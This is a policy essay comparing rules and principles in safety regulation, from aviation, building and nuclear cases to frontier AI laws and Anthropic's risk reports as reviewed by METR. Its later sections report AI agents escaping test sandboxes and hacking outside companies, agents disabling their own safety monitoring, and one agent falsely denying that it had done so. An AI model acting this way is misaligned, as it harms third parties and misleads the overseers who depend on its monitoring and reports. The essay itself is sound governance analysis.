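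The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. It was meant to find this sort of danger. The analysts examined the compartment but made factual mistakes about the duct and rated a fire as improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009.

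He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE presented its work as finished without making clear to the ministry that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's own team did not check the work properly, and its leader delegated the task to someone with too little experience.

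Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and concentrating on the main dangers. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority because the people responsible for supporting an aircraft within a budget had also been judging whether it was airworthy.

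### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the outside wall and climbed the building, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

English building law had relied on functional requirements since the mid-1980s. Outside walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. On any ordinary reading, the walls of Grenfell Tower did not meet this requirement. But "adequately" is hard to apply, so architects, builders and inspectors turned to the government's guidance, Approved Document B, and many treated it as law.

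The guidance accepted panels whose surface met a rating called Class 0, which was based on small tests of how flames spread over a surface. A panel with a thin metal skin could do well in those tests however dangerous its core was, so the rating was a poor proxy for a sound aim, but the industry built to it. Large-scale tests for the government in 2001 had shown that panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. Officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance.

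The final report of Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry, published in September 2024, attributed much of the blame to "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed poor results from tests of the version used on the tower. Celotex had added fire-resistant boards to a test of its insulation and left them out of its description of the test. The refurbishment's architects, contractors and fire engineers each tended to assume somebody else had checked the fire safety of the walls, and the council's building control officers did not catch the mistake.

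The inquiry recommended a single regulator for construction, legal recognition of fire engineering as a profession, and clear warnings in the guidance that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law. The government had already banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. Parliament had also required the owners of existing high-rise blocks to prepare safety cases, so the response included both a bright-line rule and a goal-setting regime.

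### The missing conditions

The goals were reasonable in all three cases: a house should not leak, an aircraft should not catch fire, and flames should not spread quickly up a wall. The problem was that too few people were able and willing to check whether a particular design met the goal.

A regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. HSE had engineers who could find the flaws in a platform's safety case. New Zealand's building authority left difficult judgements to councils and certifiers, who often knew no more about the new claddings than the builders did. In England the government had the crucial knowledge after 2001 but did not pass it on to the people approving buildings.

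A regulator with few experts can rely on outside checkers only if they are independent and examine the evidence. New Zealand's certifiers were paid by the builders whose work they approved. English developers could likewise choose a private inspector instead of the council, and the Grenfell inquiry thought this competition created a conflict of interest. QinetiQ had less reason to please BAE, but it still failed as a checker because nobody required it to show what it had examined.

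Even a diligent checker depends on honest evidence. The laboratories used by Grenfell's suppliers tested the samples that the manufacturers gave them. A regulator can reduce this dependence by choosing the samples itself, requiring companies to disclose every test, successful or not, and punishing concealment severely. A goal-setting regime needs these powers more than a simple prescriptive one does, because the firm supplies both the safety measure and the argument that it works.

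Fixed rules would have prevented much of the harm in the two building cases. Requiring treated timber would have slowed the rot in New Zealand's houses, though it would not have kept the rain out. A ban on combustible cladding would have kept the panels off Grenfell Tower. In both cases, experts already knew about the danger when builders were relying on the flexible requirement. Once a hazard is well understood and a simple precaution controls it, a goal gives careless or dishonest firms a chance to dispute whether the precaution is needed.

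### When an expert regime becomes too cautious

Unlike the builders, Britain's nuclear industry has an expert regulator, a licence for every site and close examination of each safety case. Few people accuse it of neglecting safety, but in November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, accused it of excessive caution. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes "numerous instances" of measures that cost far more than the law required. Operators rarely challenged inspectors because they feared delay or damage to their reputation. They also treated guidance that the Office for Nuclear Regulation had written for its own inspectors as a list of requirements.

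One operator told the taskforce it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, because it believed the regulator would dislike the change. The regulator said nobody had asked it. Safety cases had also become longer and more technical, and both operators and regulators hired consultants to deal with them. The taskforce warned that people could no longer "see the wood for the trees", which makes excessive length a danger to safety as well as an expense. Haddon-Cave had made the same complaint about military safety cases sixteen years earlier, after one of them missed a fatal hazard.

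The taskforce had a brief to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper, and it relied heavily on examples and on what people in the industry told it. It did not measure how often operators exceed what the law requires. Some of its examples have little to do with goal-setting. At Winfrith in Dorset, a change of regulator halted asbestos removal for a year and cost about £8.5 million, because the operator had to obtain a licence that its contractor already held.

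Among other changes, the taskforce recommended replacing the gross disproportion test from *Edwards* with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, all things considered. Nail (2025), whose law firm had urged the taskforce to replace the old test, points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that a judge in the UK's highest court criticised gross disproportion in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. In the worked example, if "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, the operator could refuse the £2 million measure whoever the 50 people were. The new wording would not specify the factor, so the uncertainty would remain while the presumption in favour of safety became weaker.

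The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations and published its plan for carrying them out in March 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of them by September, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms are based on assumption instead of evidence and play down the risks to safety.

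ONR has since published a policy explaining that relevant good practice informs its inspectors' judgement and that the law does not prescribe it, which was always the case. Operators who are afraid to disagree with an inspector will probably keep treating good practice as a set of rules until some of them depart from it, defend their reasons and get their projects approved.

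## Do today's frontier AI laws use rules or principles?

Today's frontier AI laws use both rules and principles. Fixed rules determine which companies the laws cover and when those companies must file documents. The safety requirements are broad duties, and each developer decides how to meet them and writes down its decisions. The European Union has the most demanding law, the AI Act of 2024. California and New York have passed shorter ones, and the UK relies on existing regulators and voluntary agreements.

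### The EU's threshold and its broad duty

The *EU AI Act* (2024) keeps its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

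The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a rule, and like a speed limit it is a proxy, because the danger depends on what the model can do. The Act therefore allows for judgement on both sides of the line. A developer above it can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it with equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer that stopped training just short of 10^25 would therefore gain less than the companies that wrote their leases one month short of the accounting threshold. The Commission can also change the number as technology develops.

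Once a model is in the group, the duties become much less exact. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from developing the model. The definition of systemic risk given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article doesn't specify how much risk is too much, or when a developer must hold a model back.

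Article 55 contains three other duties. The developer must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Builders and inspectors struggled to apply the same word, "adequate", to the walls of Grenfell Tower.

This is the Act's original wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

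### How the Code of Practice fills in the duty

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and its Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into a procedure. A company that signs the code starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risk. It then examines each model for four dangers: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks.

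The company tests the model and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. It should go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the company must then send the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards before placing the model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

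The report resembles an offshore safety case, except that the developer does not have to wait for the regulator to accept it.

The Code is most exact about reporting deadlines, replacing "without undue delay" with a set number of days that depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk.

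The Code leaves developers to decide the central question of how much risk is acceptable, and requires them to justify the levels they set. The drafters had little choice in 2025, because there was no agreed way to measure the chance that a model would escape control.

### A partial shield

Signing the Code gives a developer an easier way to show that it complies with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and signatories benefit from "increased trust". A developer that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter.

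Signing gives a company limited protection. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that it does not create the "presumption of conformity" that comes with following an official European technical standard. The AI Office may still count a company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by some other adequate means that it complies.

Those terms push developers towards the Code even where another method might work better. A signatory can show that it followed a measure in the Code, while a company with its own method has to persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough. Approved Document B gained its authority over English builders in the same way, as did FinCEN's 90-day suggestion over American banks.

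Some of the materials for a checklist already exist. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, produced a template for a company's safety framework, with a key showing which passages come from the Code or the Act. One of its headings is "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". A template can help a developer notice a gap, but filling in that section is much easier than having a healthy risk culture. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide, which would give developers elsewhere a reason to copy it too.

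The Code also contains some protection against this. Signatories commit to search for dangers that are not on its list, and they may use alternative methods that work at least as well. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. Regular discussion of real cases is one of Black's conditions for principles to work, although the same meetings could lead everyone to adopt one cautious reading.

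How developers approach these reports will depend largely on how the AI Office responds to the first few. Developers will learn that their reasoning matters if the Office challenges a report that is complete but poorly reasoned. If it objects only to missing sections, they will focus on including every section.

### California lets developers write their own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

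Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and it must involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control.

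SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but does not set the content of the safeguards. This makes the law a form of management-based regulation. Unusually, the developer's own wording becomes enforceable, so the developer chooses how specific its obligations will be.

Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that answers more than 40 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions. Another writes that it will apply "appropriate safeguards" to models with advanced biological capabilities. If both release a model that scores 45 per cent, California's attorney general could easily prove that the first company broke its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second did. A lawyer who wants to protect the company will therefore prefer the vaguer promise, although the specific one does more for safety.

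Other pressures discourage vagueness. Customers and journalists can compare the published frameworks, and a company that has signed the EU's Code has to define its levels of risk for the AI Office anyway. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so an exact promise need not be permanent. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Black recommends this kind of defence to reduce interpretive risk.

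SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines are exact, but the definition of an incident is narrow and partly a matter of judgement. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody.

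### New York, Washington and London

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version included a principle about results, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the amended law follows California's text closely. It drops the ban and instead requires developers to publish a framework. It also gives them 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

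The penalties differ far more than the duties do. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |

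By Craswell and Calfee's reasoning, a $50 million safeguard would not be worth buying to avoid one California fine, but it might be to avoid a European one. The state laws have to rely more on publicity and on staff who come forward. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI regulation. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption requires an Act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

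Britain adopted principles without putting them in a statute. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. None of those regulators was specifically responsible for frontier developers. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

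### The duties side by side

| Duty | Source | Form | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | Rule | Whether a model is an exception |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU AI Act | Principle | Methods, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | EU AI Act | Principle | What is adequate |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | EU AI Act | Principle | How serious, and how soon |
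| Report them within 2 to 15 days | Code of Practice | Rule | Which category the incident falls into |
| Send a model report before release | Code of Practice | Rule on timing, management-based in content | Whether the reasoning is good enough |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53, RAISE Act | Management-based | Almost all of the framework's content |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | SB 53, RAISE Act | Rule | Whether the incident meets the definition |

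The exact requirements in these laws mostly concern paperwork and dates. None of the laws sets a bright-line rule for a model's behaviour or containment comparable to Britain's requirement for shut-down valves on offshore pipelines.

### The Commission's first inquiries

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require safeguards after an evaluation raises serious concern, and restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

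The first test came from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

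In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to count as "serious" and require a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that, in practice, the companies have been deciding what to report and when.

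Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

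Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs more staff and expertise to use them.

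### When the boundary meets the duty

The companies may have a defence regardless of how careful they were. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes unreleased models that a company is using for research or prototyping. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover a break-out during a test.

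The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it expressly covers risks that stem from development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers could answer that the article concerns dangers built into a model during development and still present when customers get it.

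Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well, even though hacking a real company affected the real world.

The Commission could also base an argument on internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may therefore cover models that the public never sees. However, under the Act's definition, a company puts a system into service for its own use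 only if that use is "in the Union", and a developer might use its research models only in California.

The point matters for the Hugging Face case because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

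Suppose two of a developer's models escape from the same test and do the same damage, but the developer released one last year and has not released the other. On the narrow reading, the developer answers to the AI Office only for the released model, even though the unreleased one is probably more capable and has had less time to acquire safeguards. An order to withdraw a model from sale would also have no effect on one that was never on sale. The boundary is under-inclusive, like the accounting definition that left out orphan subsidiaries, and it gives developers a reason to keep calling their work research.

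The broad reading also has a drawback. The exemption exists so that researchers can experiment without a regulator's supervision, and it would give the largest developers very little of that freedom if the duty began with training. A company that had relied on the wording of Article 2(8) could fairly complain that the Commission had later changed its meaning, as firms complained about the review of British pension sales.

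The Act gives such a company some protection. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a developer that had reasonably interpreted an unclear exemption would argue that its infringement was neither. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

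## What is the case for regulating frontier AI by principles first?

Today's laws leave most safety decisions to developers, partly because the drafters did not know what else to require. Schuett and colleagues argue that this is the right way to begin, as long as a regulator closely monitors how developers use that freedom. They first published the proposal in 2024, a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and revised it in August 2025. Four of the five researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford.

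They recommend that governments start with three things. The law should require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing the risks from their systems "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent outsiders should closely oversee how developers do this. Governments should also urgently build up their regulators' ability to judge whether a developer has done enough.

The oversight would be intrusive. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, as American examiners do in large banks. Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies. Only companies at the frontier would face this level of oversight, because most AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks.

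The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged and regulators gained experience. American nuclear regulation became less specific over time, but Schuett and colleagues point out that AI companies know more than their regulators, whereas early nuclear regulators knew more than the companies because the US military had developed the technology first.

### Choosing how specific a duty should be

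The proposal calls for two decisions about each duty, with four questions to guide each decision. The first decision is the upper limit on how specific the requirement should be, beyond which it would probably burden developers too much or miss its aim. The second is whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail.

| How specific should the requirement be at most? | Who should specify it? |
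|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risk? | Who has the expertise and information? |
| Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risk? | How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? |
| How important is legal certainty? | Whose incentives match the aim of the requirement? |
| Do developers' incentives match the aim of the requirement? | Can the body that delegates the work oversee the body that does it? |

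The answers can conflict. If people understand a risk poorly, the requirement should stay general. A specific rule might still reduce the risk, but Schuett and colleagues expect it to be less effective or more onerous than necessary. If developers would profit by reading a general duty narrowly, the requirement should be more specific, or officials should supervise developers much more closely. Legal certainty usually favours specific rules, though a long list of technical rules can be harder to comply with than a simple principle.

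Choosing who writes the detailed requirements involves similar trade-offs. A legislature usually takes longest to change its requirements. Standards bodies can also be slow if they need consensus, and industry may dominate them. A regulator can often act faster, but one that cares only about preventing accidents may ignore lost innovation.

Schuett and colleagues do not weight their eight questions, so two officials could answer all of them identically and still disagree about what to require. Diver found the same weakness in lists of factors for judging whether a pilot should stop flying. Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and admit that they are unsure exactly where many duties belong.

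### Two duties with different answers

The proposal applies the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. One is the capability-scaling policy, in which a company decides in advance which model capabilities would call for more safeguards. The company commits to testing for those capabilities, lists the safeguards it would add, and promises to pause if it cannot put them in place. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt such policies.

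Schuett and colleagues would keep this requirement general because the risks are poorly understood, companies have only recently begun to set capability thresholds, and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. The law might require each developer to have a policy and might set out the policy's purpose and main parts. No public body is well placed to write the details, because companies hold most of the expertise and data and the details may have to change quickly. Regulators should instead examine the policies that companies write.

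Requirements to report information, by contrast, can be quite specific. Governments already know roughly what kinds of information they want, and many developers publish model cards, which summarise a model's design, tests and limitations. Developers also have a reason to withhold information that competitors could use. A regulator should write the requirements, because collecting information is ordinary work for regulators and industry has less influence over regulators than over standards bodies.

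The EU's experience in its first year only partly supports this. The Code of Practice set exact reporting deadlines without much trouble, but developers and officials still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. Defining which events a company must report is harder than listing the information a government wants.

Security falls between the two. The details vary between companies, which makes general rules hard to write, but a regulator can draw on national security agencies, which know a great deal about spies and hackers that AI companies don't.

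### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case gives the regulator an argument to examine when there is no detailed rule to check compliance against. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at something similar for AI in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company published the report with an internal review and one by METR, which had seen the unredacted drafts. METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

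By August 2026 the exercise had grown to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of eight numbered claims on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". If it did exist, the report claims, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

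Numbered claims let a reviewer see where the argument is weakest, but the conclusion depends heavily on what terms like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" mean. Suppose they mean a 1 per cent and a 70 per cent chance. The remaining risk is then 0.3 per cent. If they mean 5 and 55 per cent, it is 2.25 per cent, more than seven times as high. Both readings are reasonable, so a regulator would have to insist on numbers or agreed definitions.

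The claims may also depend on one another. A model that could hide its aims from testers might also be good at avoiding the monitoring meant to catch it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Offshore inspectors do not have this problem, because a valve does not behave differently when it is being tested.

A safety case also has to match what the company does. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier. A reviewer who read only the safety case could have approved it without learning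 that the filters were off. Offshore operators need an independent person to verify their critical equipment for the same reason.

### What METR could find out

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what a capable outsider can learn from such documents. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests no longer revealed much. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

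METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. The Nimrod safety case needed this kind of scrutiny but did not get it.

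METR had much more access when it examined the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. To find out how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI.

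Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but still short of double (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

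The version METR read was less definite than the public statement. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two.

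In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's own estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

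This episode supports the argument against writing detailed rules too early. A legislature that had put "twice as fast" into law would have had an exact number with no agreed way to measure it. METR's eleven weeks of privileged access narrowed the disagreement but did not end it.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore learned less than METR did, but METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

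An earlier, shorter review in October had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A regulator with legal powers would not need a developer's permission to conduct a review or publish its findings. It might still have to keep trade secrets confidential, in which case the public would have to trust its judgement.

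### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their recommendations and accept that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Requirements must be adaptable, and regulators need discretion |
| Many safety practices are new | Prescribing one too early may fail to make AI safe and may block useful products |
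| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | The law should leave them room to experiment |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Somebody must oversee them closely |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding good methods |
| Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Developers should make their case and regulators should judge it |
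| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | Vague duties are tolerable |

The first assumption has held up well. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

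OpenAI found these cases and chose to publish them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. They do show that a leading developer cannot always explain its own agents' behaviour. A regulator could hardly write a rule that removes a cause nobody has identified. But even without knowing why an agent switches off its monitoring, it could require that no agent have the means to do so.

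The risks are also changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure the length of the tasks that models complete with 50% success, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, the same length of time as the gap between the EU's duties taking effect and the Commission being able to enforce them.

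Among safety practices, the assumption is stronger for deciding how dangerous a model is than for ordinary controls. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are still immature, since Anthropic's models have outgrown many of its tests and METR finds capabilities increasingly hard to measure. But the missing bioweapon filters were an ordinary control that Anthropic already had and had failed to apply to one group of users.

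Developers have advantages in improving safety practices because they can pay high salaries and give their researchers unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for example, developed the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. However, Schuett and colleagues credit METR, a non-profit, with first developing capability-scaling policies, and METR also devised a widely used measure of what models can do. Outsiders seem able to invent tests and forms of oversight, but developers have a clearer lead in changing the models themselves.

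The evidence on incentives supports close oversight. Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence for commercial reasons, and OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. Both companies have also published embarrassing facts that no law clearly required them to disclose, so their interests are not always opposed to the public's. But competition could still put companies that are this open at a disadvantage.

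Schuett and colleagues concede that developers' bad incentives could support either form of regulation. Developers may abuse the freedom that a principle gives them, but they may also treat rules as boxes to tick or look for loopholes. For information reporting, Schuett and colleagues count these incentives as a reason to be specific. For capability-scaling policies, they rely on oversight to correct the same problem, so the case for a general duty there depends on how good the oversight is.

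The last assumption, about legal uncertainty, is easy to accept if it concerns only money. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and a company that size can afford lawyers and survive a fine. But it won't necessarily respond well to uncertainty, because wealth makes both defensive compliance and avoidance easier. Schwarcz expected the people most worth suing to choose the most defensive reading of a principle, and McBarnet found that taxpayers with good lawyers were the ones who could avoid the purpose of a law.

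### Can regulators judge what they could not write?

The case for principles first assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but know enough, or soon will, to judge what developers propose. Both can be true, just as an editor can spot a bad argument without being able to write a good book. Schuett and colleagues think assessment is significantly easier than specification, and suggest that regulators consult independent experts where they lack knowledge.

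METR's reviews support this up to a point, since its staff found real faults in Anthropic's reasoning without having built the models. But METR specialises in this work, and Anthropic cooperated. Earlier safety cases and building inspections show that assessment can fail badly when the assessor is ignorant, hurried or too trusting. No government has yet shown that it can examine a frontier developer's safety case as thoroughly as METR did.

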